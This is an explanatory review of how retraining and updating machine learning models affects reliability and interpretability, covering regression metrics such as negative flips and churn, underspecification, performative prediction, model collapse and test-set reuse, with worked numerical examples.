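# Reliability and interpretability of machine learning models: what repeated updates can and cannot improve

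## Model updates, reliability and interpretability: the basic terms

A machine learning model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a photograph, a patient's record or a typed question, and returns an output, such as a label, a risk score or an answer. Its behaviour comes from examples rather than rules written by a programmer. After releasing a model, developers usually retrain it, adjust it for a new purpose or replace it, mostly because the newer version scores better on a test. A better score means more right answers on average. It does not show whether the new version fails less erratically, whether a person can find out why it answers as it does, or whether it still handles the cases the old version handled well.

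### Training and updating

Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, explains that during training the network processes examples, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. After very many adjustments, the network's abilities are stored in its weights, and no engineer has chosen what any one weight represents.

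Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, go through several stages. In pre-training, developers train a network on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months to produce a base model with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning trains that model further, usually on less data and for a narrower purpose, such as interpreting radiological images. Reinforcement learning rewards some outputs and penalises others, based on people's preferences or on a check that a computer can run, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. Finally, developers connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, a web search tool or a filter for harmful content.

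An update is any change that alters the model's behaviour. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual cycle for a commercial model, in which the team gets more training data, devises new input features, improves the learning algorithm and launches another version. Sometimes the team replaces the architecture (the arrangement and size of the network) and trains the new network from scratch. Training a large language model from scratch costs so much that developers often fine-tune the existing one again, or give it access to a database of recent facts.

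Two kinds of update leave a model's weights unchanged. A developer can rewrite the prompt, which is the text of instructions that the model receives with each request, or change the serving software, which runs the model on a company's computers and returns its answers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists the number of other requests on a server among the things that can vary an unchanged model's output, even with deliberate randomness switched off. If server load can change the output, so can a software update that groups requests differently.

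### Reliability

Reliability is how steadily and predictably a model succeeds and fails, as distinct from how often it succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University based their account of reliability on safety engineering practice in aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and industrial process control, where they found four requirements common to all of these fields. They then applied the requirements to AI agents, which are language models that use tools to do things such as change a booking or edit a file.

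The first requirement is consistency, whether a model gives the same result when it repeats a task. An airline's chatbot is inconsistent if it grants a traveller's refund request but refuses her husband's identical request about the same booking. Robustness is whether performance holds up when a tool fails or when conditions change in ways that should not matter. A chatbot that carries out "cancel my subscription" but mishandles "end my plan" lacks robustness. Predictability is whether a user can tell beforehand which results to trust, as when a translation app's errors are in the sentences it flagged as doubtful. Safety, in the Princeton group's narrow sense, is about how bad the failures are. For example, deleting a photo album is a worse failure than putting a holiday photograph in the wrong folder.

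Accuracy, the share of tasks that a model gets right, measures none of this. Suppose two booking agents each succeed in 90% of attempts. The first always completes the same 90 tasks out of 100 and fails the other ten. The second has a 90% chance of completing each task on every run. To score consistency, Rabanser and colleagues take the success rate *p* of each task over repeated runs, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average over the tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The first agent therefore scores 1 and the second 0.64. Over five runs of the whole list, the first agent completes 90 tasks every time, while the second completes about 59 every time, on average.

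The group measures robustness by dividing accuracy under altered conditions by accuracy under normal ones, with a maximum of 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 90% to 72% when someone rephrases its instructions scores 0.8, while a weaker agent that stays at 60% scores 1. The first agent would rank higher in a single test run with fixed wording.

Predictability has two parts that are easy to confuse, calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. It discriminates well if it assigns higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. A model that assigns 80% confidence to every answer and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a user decide which answers to check.

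Accuracy counts a badly formatted reply and a deleted database as one failure each. To measure safety, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the breach, and subtract the result from 1. They leave this score out of their overall average because an agent that does the most severe kind of damage in one task out of a hundred still scores 0.99.

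The Princeton group says all four dimensions are independent of raw capability. This is true of imperfect agents, but an agent that succeeds at every task on every run is consistent by definition. The distinction between reliability and capability matters in practice because the group found only small gains in reliability over 24 months in which models improved rapidly. Choosing these four dimensions also involved judgment. The group calls its metrics partly subjective and acknowledges that a writer looking for new ideas may not want a model to follow the same path each time.

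### Interpretability

Interpretability is how well a person can find out why a model produces its outputs. People use the word for several quite different things.

Some models are simple enough to understand by reading their weights or rules. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a model that computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ from two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂. The weights explain the model because each one is the amount the output changes when its input increases by one. A short list of if-then rules for granting a loan is also simple enough to read.

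People can't understand a network with billions of weights by reading the weights, so developers often compute an explanation afterwards with a separate method. Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to an output. For images, the result is a saliency map, which highlights the important pixels. The most basic method calculates how quickly the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would change the output. For example, an applicant who was refused a loan would have got it with $2,000 more in yearly income.

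Other researchers study the network's internal parts. In an image model, the early layers may detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers may combine into faces or objects. To test whether a group of units detects faces, a researcher can change those units' values during a run and see whether the output changes as expected.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, seems to make the models easier to interpret because anyone can follow it, but it may not record the computation that produced the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the chain of thought with a riddle about something that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that doesn't write out its reasoning answers "sugar cube", while a reasoning model considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle in writing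 before settling on the coffee bean.

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model actually computed, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) draws this distinction and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case where legal consequences follow. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between the two properties in explanations that language models wrote in plain English. It used GPT-4o to judge plausibility, and its sample was so small that the paper itself urges caution, so a plausible explanation is only weak evidence of a faithful one.

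An explanation's stability is also a poor guide to whether it reflects what the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues took a trained image network and replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, until nothing it had learned was left. They recomputed the saliency maps at each step. Maps from the plain pixel-by-pixel calculation changed, as they should. Maps from a popular method called Guided Backpropagation did not change, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without using a model. Because these maps stayed the same when the learned weights were gone, they cannot help anyone debug the model.

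*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) challenged that verdict on Guided Backpropagation. It used a different test, which hides parts of the image and checks whether the model's output changes most where the map gave the highest scores. Guided Backpropagation did substantially better on this test than the plain calculation. Two reasonable tests of faithfulness can thus rank the same methods in opposite orders, so a claim that an update made explanations more faithful means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

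The difference between stability and faithfulness matters in practice when a model is updated. Suppose the two-input model has weights of 3 and 1, and retraining changes them to 1 and 3. When both inputs are 1, both versions return 4, so users see no difference. But the second input now contributes 3 of the 4, where the first did before, and a faithful explanation has to reflect that change.

### Counting what an update breaks

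Software engineers call the loss of something that worked before an update a regression. (The statistical method of the same name is unrelated.) In a model, regression appears as negative flips, which are cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The reverse is a positive flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives examples from Qwen, a family of openly available language models. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, the correct answer on the test, but its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. Another question was how much a teacher earns in a week with five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, if each class has 15 students who each pay $15. Qwen2.5 correctly answered $7,425. Qwen3 answered $2,925, which would be the total if the week had only one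 weekday.

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 test cases right before an update and 850 after it. The update could produce this gain by correcting 100 wrong answers while introducing errors in 50 cases the old version got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

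Accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. The negative flip rate is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%, as defined in *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), which divides by all test cases. Sheng and Lu use the same name for negative flips as a share of the cases the old version got right, which here is 50 out of 800, or 6.25%. A clearer name for this second rate is the conditional negative flip rate. Multiplying it by the old version's accuracy gives the first rate, so the two differ more when the old version is less accurate. If the old version had been right on only 400 cases, the same 50 negative flips would give a negative flip rate of 5% and a conditional rate of 12.5%.

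Churn is the share of cases on which the two versions give different answers, whether right or wrong. The 150 flips make churn at least 15%. On a yes-or-no task it is exactly 15%, because two wrong answers must be the same. With many possible answers, the versions may also differ on some of the 100 cases that both get wrong, and churn can reach 25%. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) calls a change from one wrong answer to another benign, and such a change does not affect accuracy. Cormier and colleagues are more concerned about changes that bring no gain, because these can disorient users and disrupt other software that depends on the model.

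The two accuracies don't determine any of these figures. An update from 80% to 85% could fix 50 cases and break none, for a churn of only 5%. It could also fix all 200 of the old errors and break 150 cases that the old version had right, for a churn of 35%. That is the maximum, because churn can't exceed the sum of the two error rates, as *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves. High churn also makes progress harder to verify. In an example from Cormier and colleagues, one classifier is 90% accurate and its successor 91%. If every difference between them is an improvement, a team needs to label about ten differing cases to be confident that the successor is better. If churn is as high as possible, the team needs to label almost 1,000.

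The totals also don't show which groups the new errors affect. Backward Compatibility ML's *Project Overview*, the documentation of an open-source tool for comparing versions, describes a hypothetical doctor who has learned from experience to trust a hospital model for elderly patients. An update raises the model's accuracy from 80% to 90% but introduces errors for those patients, and the doctor keeps trusting it. In the 1,000-case example, all 50 breakages could fall among 100 elderly patients. If the old version was right about 90 of them and the update fixes none of its mistakes in this group, accuracy for the group drops from 90% to 40% while overall accuracy rises.

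A model that gives different answers on different runs will show flips even when a tester compares it with itself. Some of the apparent damage from an update may therefore be variation that was already there. A tester can separate the two only by running both versions repeatedly.

Developers update models mostly to improve accuracy. Two questions follow: whether reliability and interpretability improve as a by-product, and whether they improve when developers target them directly, and what developers give up in doing so. Yan and colleagues point out that a developer can bring the negative flip rate to zero simply by copying the old model. Doing that would give up any gain in accuracy.

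## What theory says repeated updating can guarantee

### Limits on new errors

Any update that changes a model's answers may introduce errors, but the accuracies before and after it limit how many. Let *a* be the old version's accuracy and *b* the new version's, on the same test cases. Positive flips add to accuracy and negative flips subtract from it, so

*b* = *a* + positive flip rate − negative flip rate

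and therefore

negative flip rate = *a* − *b* + positive flip rate.

The positive flip rate can't be less than zero, so the negative flip rate is at least *a* − *b* if accuracy falls, and at least zero if it doesn't. A negative flip is a case the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, so the negative flip rate can't exceed *a* or 1 − *b*. It must therefore lie between max(0, *a* − *b*) and min(*a*, 1 − *b*). These limits follow by counting from Yan and colleagues' definition, so they hold for every kind of model.

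| Old accuracy | New accuracy | Possible negative flip rate | Rate if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | 0 to 15% | 12% |
| 90% | 95% | 0 to 5% | 4.5% |
| 95% | 95% | 0 to 5% | 4.75% |
| 95% | 90% | 5% to 10% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0 to 0.1% | 0.099% |

The last column assumes that the two versions' errors are independent. For an update from 90% to 95%, the rate is then 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%, close to the worst possible. The rate is zero only if every case the new version gets wrong is one the old version also got wrong. Higher accuracy alone doesn't ensure this. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains that training reduces the average error over all cases and does not constrain the model's behaviour on any particular one.

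Near-perfect accuracy limits regressions. If a new version is 99.9% accurate, its negative flip rate can be at most 0.1%, whatever the old version did. For a service that handles a million cases a day, that still allows up to 1,000 regressions a day.

The limits apply to one update at a time, so over a series of updates users can keep running into new failures even if accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model stays at 95% accuracy through ten updates, and each update moves the errors to cases that no earlier version got wrong. By the end, 55% of the cases have failed under at least one of the eleven versions. If errors are instead independent across versions, the figure is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%.

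### Many models with the same accuracy

In practice, two versions' errors overlap, because some cases are hard for both. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) shows how much, using 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% and varied by only about a tenth of a percentage point, but on average two copies gave different answers on 16% of the test images.

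When two models are equally accurate, negative and positive flips are equal in number, so replacing one copy with another would break at most 8% of all cases. If their errors were independent, the replacement would break 18%. The overlap in their errors therefore prevents more than half of the potential breakage, but a team could still break several percent of its cases by retraining the same model on the same data, with no gain in accuracy.

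D'Amour and colleagues attribute this to underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that perform equally well on test cases like the training data. Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the rate at which people infect one another (β) and the number of days an infected person stays infectious (*D*). Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, so only that difference can be estimated from early data. Values of β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so do β = 0.7 and *D* = 2, so both pairs fit the early case counts equally well. But the model predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair, and less than 5% with the second.

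The statistician Leo Breiman had earlier called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The effect can also occur in models simpler than neural networks. A developer who wants a formula that uses five of 30 available measurements can choose from 142,506 combinations, and many of them may fit the data almost equally well. If the measurements tend to rise and fall together, more data from the same source may not settle the choice.

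The training data therefore don't determine which of the equally good models a retraining will produce. D'Amour and colleagues found that such models differ mainly on inputs unlike the training data. On heavily pixelated photographs, the standard deviation of accuracy among the ResNet-50 copies was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs gave almost no indication of how well it would do on the pixelated ones.

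Calibration can vary in the same way. The group trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on images from the four types of camera in the training data, but markedly different calibration on images from a fifth type. If a clinic bought that fifth type of camera and then installed a retrained copy of its model, predictions with the same confidence score could be correct more or less often than before, even though the developer's test results had not changed.

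The reasons for a model's outputs can change too. In another experiment, the researchers trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. The versions agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. They then checked whether each version rated a sentence about, for example, a doctor as closer to the same sentence about a woman or about a man. The correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions. Similarly accurate versions can therefore rely on gender stereotypes to very different degrees, and faithful explanations of their outputs would differ accordingly.

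Larger models may reduce the problem without removing it. The group also tested 30 copies of a larger image model that was pre-trained on 300 million images and then trained on ImageNet. These copies were 86.2% accurate and gave different answers on only 6.4% of images, so swapping one for another would cause new errors on at most 3.2% of images. However, all 30 started from the same pre-trained weights, while each ResNet-50 started from scratch. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from size, the extra data or the shared starting point.

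In a similar test on skin conditions, accuracy for one skin type varied among ten copies by more than chance would easily explain, but D'Amour and colleagues call that result exploratory. They changed little besides the random seed, while a real update usually changes the data or the network as well, so their experiments probably understate how much equally accurate models can differ.

### When a model changes its own data

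The discussion so far has assumed that the data stay the same after an update, but a model in use can change the data that its developers collect for the next version. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the customer a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Hospital models can similarly affect their own data, because doctors treat the patients a model flags.

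Perdomo and colleagues describe repeated retraining with a simple rule. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. D(θ) is the data that arise when people use that model, and the loss ℓ(*Z*; θ) measures the model's error on a case *Z*. Each new version is then

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(*Z*; θ) over data *Z* drawn from D(θₜ).

The team deploys version *t*, collects the resulting data, and trains the next version to fit those data as closely as possible. A model is stable if retraining on the data its own use produces returns the same model. A model is optimal if no other model would have a lower average loss when each is measured on the data its own use produces.

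Take a shop that forecasts how many units of a product it will sell each day and sets up a display to match, so that a higher forecast leads to higher sales. Suppose sales are 10 plus *e* times the forecast. Retraining sets the next forecast to the sales that followed the last one:

next forecast = 10 + *e* × last forecast.

If *e* is 0.5 and the first forecast is 0, the next four are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75. Each round halves the distance to 20, and retraining would leave a forecast of 20 unchanged because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. If *e* is 1.2, the next four are 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and they keep growing because no forecast of zero or more matches the sales that it causes.

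The general theorem from Perdomo and colleagues says that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning how far they can shift when the model's parameters change by a given amount. The loss must also be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction like a bowl, and γ is its minimum curvature. The loss must be smooth too, and β limits how quickly its slope can change when either the parameters or the data change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the shop example β and γ are equal, so the condition is that *e* is less than 1.

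The researchers prove that none of these conditions can be dropped. If the loss is linear rather than bowl-shaped, retraining can alternate between two extreme models forever, however weak the feedback. It can also alternate if a small change in the model can change the data abruptly. For example, suppose an app forecasts congestion on a road from 0 to 1, and every driver avoids the road when the forecast is a half or more but takes it otherwise. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 and never reaches the best forecast, which is a half.

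A team can dampen some of these swings by keeping older data. Suppose higher forecasts reduce sales, so that sales are 10 minus 1.2 times the forecast. If the shop retrains only on the latest round, the forecasts swing ever more widely. If it retrains on the latest two rounds, the swings die out and the forecast settles at about 4.5. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves more generally that training on data from several past rounds can widen the range of conditions under which retraining converges. Its upper limit on the change between successive models is tightest with two rounds of data and is no longer an improvement beyond five. Older data would not make the forecasts settle in the first example, where *e* was 1.2, because there they grow steadily rather than swinging.

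Retraining can converge to a stable model that is not the best one. In the shop example with *e* = 0.5, the stable model is also the best, because a forecast of 20 is exactly right. Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample with a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the prediction. Suppose the chance is 70%, plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. Retraining settles on a prediction of 75%, and the true chance of heads is then also 75%. But the prediction with the lowest average squared error is 83.3%. It raises the chance of heads to 76.7%, which makes the outcome easier to predict. The error falls from 0.188 to 0.183, even though the prediction is now almost seven percentage points too high. In this case retraining produces a well-calibrated model, and a developer who wanted the lowest error would have to give up calibration.

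The group also proved that stable and optimal models must be close together when the data are not very sensitive to the model and the loss meets certain conditions. However, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model has the highest loss of all, including some where the feedback is weak enough for retraining to converge. In those cases, a team would see its model change less with each update and might take this as a sign of success.

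### Training on a model's own outputs

Generative models, which produce text or images, can affect their future training data more directly, because people publish their outputs online and developers collect online text to train the next version. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that when each generation of a model is trained on the previous one's output, the models first lose rare kinds of content and eventually produce outputs with very little variety. They call this process model collapse.

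The main cause is that every sample is finite. Suppose one word in a thousand is "otter" and a model generates 1,000 words for its successor to learn from. There is a 37% chance that "otter" doesn't appear. If it doesn't, a successor that learns only from this sample never produces the word, and neither does any later model. For a simple model that copies the frequencies in its training sample exactly, Shumailov and colleagues show that the process must end with a model that repeats a single word. The problem can be worse if a network is too limited to represent the data or if training fails to find the best fit.

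The loss of variety is easiest to calculate for a normal distribution (the bell curve). Suppose we fit a curve to 100 samples, draw 100 new samples from that curve, and repeat. The usual maximum-likelihood fit calculates variance around the sample's own average and divides by 100, which makes the estimate 1% too low on average. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

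Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects this bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but it doesn't prevent collapse. A typical run retains only about 36% of the original variance after 100 rounds, while a few runs end up with a very large variance that keeps the average from falling. Shumailov and colleagues prove that, even with the corrected formula, the variance eventually shrinks to zero with probability 1.

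Larger samples slow the process. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated that a normal distribution loses its spread over roughly as many rounds as there are samples in each round. They also found that the time a model takes to forget a word is approximately proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. A model therefore forgets rare words first, and presumably rare facts too. A test made up mostly of common cases might not show the loss for many updates.

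Shumailov and colleagues also tested a real language model, the 125-million-parameter OPT-125m. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned each later generation on a dataset of the same size generated by the previous one. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. The first model scored 34. When later generations had no access to the original articles, their perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original articles, performance got only slightly worse. However, they also trained each model for twice as long in this second experiment, so the original data may not account for the whole difference.

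Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that developers don't usually throw away old data when they collect new data. They compared replacing each dataset with accumulating them, using a model that fits a straight-line relationship between inputs and outputs. If the first model's error is *E*, the error after *n* rounds is

with replacement: *E* × *n*

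with accumulation: *E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²).

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are. After 100 rounds, replacement has multiplied the error by 100, while accumulation has raised it by less than two-thirds. Accumulation adds less error each round because each new batch of generated data is a smaller share of the total. The tenth batch is a tenth of the data, and because the calculation squares errors, its noise adds only a hundredth as much error as the first batch's.

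The group found a similar pattern in neural networks. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Performance fell from generation to generation when newly generated stories replaced the old ones, but stayed the same or improved when the stories accumulated. Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the researchers tested replacing the old stories with an equally large set of generated ones. Performance still got worse, though more slowly, so the benefit of accumulation came partly from keeping the original stories and not only from having more data.

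These results are good evidence that keeping the original data prevents runaway deterioration, but they don't show that a model can keep improving by learning from its own outputs. In the straight-line model, the error never falls below its starting value. The "real" data in the language experiments came from TinyStories, a collection written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rather than by people. In a third experiment, with images of faces, accumulation slowed the deterioration but didn't stop it. Later generations still varied in major features such as gender but no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment with a different network and a much smaller dataset, where performance deteriorated quickly even though data accumulated.

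Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word for an error that grows without limit, while Shumailov and colleagues include the early loss of rare content. The face model had collapsed under the second definition, though perhaps not under the first. The early losses matter for reliability because they affect people with unusual requests first.

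### Reusing a test set

Everything so far assumes that a team knows how accurate its versions are. Repeated updating can undermine that knowledge too, because teams usually check each new version against the same test cases. Suppose a team trains 100 versions that are all truly 90% accurate, tests them on the same 1,000 cases and keeps the one with the highest score. If the versions' errors are independent, that score will typically be about 92.4%. The extra 2.4 points are luck and will disappear on new cases.

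The problem gets worse when a team uses earlier scores to build later versions. For example, a team could test 100 programs that guess at random on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, reverse the answers of every program that scored below 50%, and let all 100 vote. The majority vote would be right about 60% of the time on those same questions, but only half the time on new ones.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied this problem in machine learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit models and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Their method, also called the Ladder, shows a new score only when a submission beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the team learns very little from small variations. Blum and Hardt proved that this keeps the leaderboard accurate even when teams base their submissions on earlier scores. They also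 found it worked well on real submissions from a competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts such contests.

*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculated that the number of test cases needed for this protection grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls and to the cube of the accuracy required. Halving the acceptable error therefore takes about eight times as many cases. A company whose teams share what they learn from one internal test is in much the same position as a participant with several accounts.

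Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked in 2019 whether years of reuse had spoiled two of the most popular image tests, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They collected new images by following the original procedures as closely as possible and tested a wide range of existing models on them. Accuracy was noticeably lower on the new images, which Recht and colleagues concluded were probably slightly harder. But the models that did better on the old tests generally did better on the new ones too, which would be surprising if their lead came from overfitting to the old images. Test-set reuse therefore did less harm in this case than theory allows. The old tests remained a fairly good guide to which model was better, though a poor guide to the accuracy users would get on new images.

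### Assumptions that fail for large neural networks

The limits on negative flips hold for neural networks of any size, as long as each case has a single correct answer and both versions are compared on the same cases. The convergence theorem for repeated retraining is harder to apply to neural networks, because it requires a strongly convex loss, which has only one lowest point. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, rearranges the weights without changing the network's outputs. If one arrangement has the lowest possible loss, the other does too, so the loss can't be strongly convex.

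*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any one of the theorem's assumptions fails. It may still converge. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank whose loan applicants adjust their financial details to get a better credit score. In one version of the simulation, the bank improved its model by one small step each round. None of the settings the researchers tried met the theoretical condition for this method, but the model still converged when applicants could adjust their details only slightly, though not when they could adjust them a great deal.

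*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids the problem by analyzing a network's predictions instead of its weights. It assumes that people respond to what a model predicts, which is more realistic, since a loan applicant never sees the weights. Two networks with different weights and identical predictions then produce the same data, and the loss no longer has to be convex in the weights. The theory still assumes that each retraining finds the best possible network for the latest data. Developers of large models can't check this, and they usually stop training when it becomes too expensive or brings too little improvement.

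Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same data, no matter when it is used. A fraud detector is unlikely to meet this condition, because criminals learn and may respond differently to the same detector a year later. Retraining then has to keep up with data that may change even after the model has stopped changing.

The calculations on model collapse also simplify what developers do. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use a linear model with more data points than parameters, which is not true of many neural networks. After the first round, they add only unfiltered outputs from a single line of models. They leave the effects of fresh human data and human filtering to future work. Large language models also learn from text generated by other companies' models, and *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) points out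 that few studies have looked at the long-term effects.

Finally, the theory of test-set reuse assumes that developers learn about the test cases only through their scores. A language model's training data, drawn from large parts of the web, may include the test questions and answers themselves. The Ladder does not protect against this, because it controls only what the leaderboard reveals.

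## Comparing old and new versions case by case

The accuracies of two versions only set limits on how many cases an update can break. Finding the actual number requires running both versions on the same cases and counting those the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Early comparisons used classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list, and later ones cover large language models.

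### Image and text classifiers

Yan and colleagues compared pairs of image classifiers on ImageNet photographs, changing one thing between the old version and the new. The last column of the table gives the conditional negative flip rate.

| Change | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Negative flips, share of all cases | Share of old successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain ResNet-18 from a new random start | 69.8% | 69.7% | 6.4% | 9.2% |
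| Replace ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 | 69.8% | 74.2% | 4.9% | 7.0% |
| Replace ResNet-18 with DenseNet-161 | 69.8% | 77.1% | 4.0% | 5.8% |
| Double the training images per category | 71.4% | 76.4% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| Increase the categories from 500 to 1,000 | 80.7% | 76.4% | 8.1% | 10.0% |

Retraining ResNet-18 did not improve accuracy, and 6.4% of all cases went from correct to incorrect. Replacing it with ResNet-50 raised accuracy by more than four points, and only 4.9% of cases went from correct to incorrect. The upgrade caused fewer new errors than a retraining in which only chance had changed, which suggests that most new errors come from training a new network at all. Moving from AlexNet to ResNet-152, several generations of design later, removed a large share of the old errors but still introduced new ones in 3% of cases.

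The update that added categories is different, because the new version had to choose among twice as many labels. Yan and colleagues tested it only on the original 500 categories, where accuracy fell by 4.4 points. At least 4.4% of the test cases must therefore have gone from right to wrong, and the actual figure was nearly double that.

Starting both versions from the same pre-trained weights didn't help much. When the group repeated the fine-tuning on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, 7.8% of cases still broke, which is 32% of the number that independent errors would produce. The figure was 30% for the ImageNet networks, which were trained from scratch.

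Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, did similar experiments with language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two questions mean the same. Their old version was a fine-tuned BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters. On the four tasks they report in most detail, fine-tuning it again with a different random seed introduced new errors in between 2.3% and 4.2% of all cases. Averaged over seven tasks, a new seed introduced errors in 4.3% of cases, and a switch to BERT-large, which has three times as many parameters, did so in 4.6%. The larger model was about 1.5 points more accurate, but users would have seen almost as many new errors from retraining the old model with no improvement.

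The highest negative flip rate in the main comparison, 10.7%, came from replacing BERT-base with a smaller design called ALBERT on the grammar task. Accuracy fell by 6.3 points, which made more than half of those flips unavoidable. A single comparison can also mislead. Xie and colleagues paired 20 old copies of BERT-base with 20 new ones on a small paraphrase test, and the negative flip rate averaged 4.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A team comparing one new version with one old one could easily get a figure a third too high or too low.

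To look for patterns in what broke, the group then generated 500 sentence pairs for each of ten language skills, such as recognising that a sentence keeps its meaning when a synonym replaces an adjective. The old version had passed the synonym test perfectly. One copy of BERT-large failed 42% of the same cases, and the average across five copies was 77%. The old version had also made almost no mistakes on one test of active and passive sentences, but the five copies failed 96% of cases on average. Models tended to pass or fail nearly all the cases in a test, no doubt partly because the sentences came from templates and were similar. An update can therefore remove a whole skill while the overall score rises, if the ordinary test set rarely tests that skill.

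### Updates with noisy training data

Retraining can make even a very simple model fail on cases it used to get right. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, trained 25 pairs of models to predict credit risk. Each model added up weighted inputs and turned the total into a probability. Both models in a pair learned from the same 6,000 examples and were about 70.5% accurate, but the second got 5.5% of the first one's correct cases wrong, or 3.9% of all cases. These models have a single best fit to the data, so the two presumably differed because training stopped before reaching it.

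Different pairs of old and new versions also broke different cases. As Srivastava and colleagues added pairs, the number of test cases that had flipped at least once rose to about 800, or 40% of the test set, before levelling off. A customer whose case is still handled correctly after one retraining may therefore get a wrong result after the next.

The group mainly studied what happens when a team adds more data of lower quality, as teams often do when careful labelling is too expensive. They trained the old version on a small, clean dataset. The new version started from the old one's weights and was trained on a larger dataset with deliberate errors. In one experiment, BERT learned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, first from 400 reviews and then from 1,600. The researchers reversed some of the labels on reviews that contained the word "comedy". When they reversed between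 40% and 47% of these labels, the new version was more accurate on both positive and negative reviews but less accurate on comedies. At 47%, comedies made up about 60% of the newly broken cases, compared with 20% when there were no wrong labels. A team that only checked accuracy separately for positive and negative reviews would have missed the drop in accuracy on comedies.

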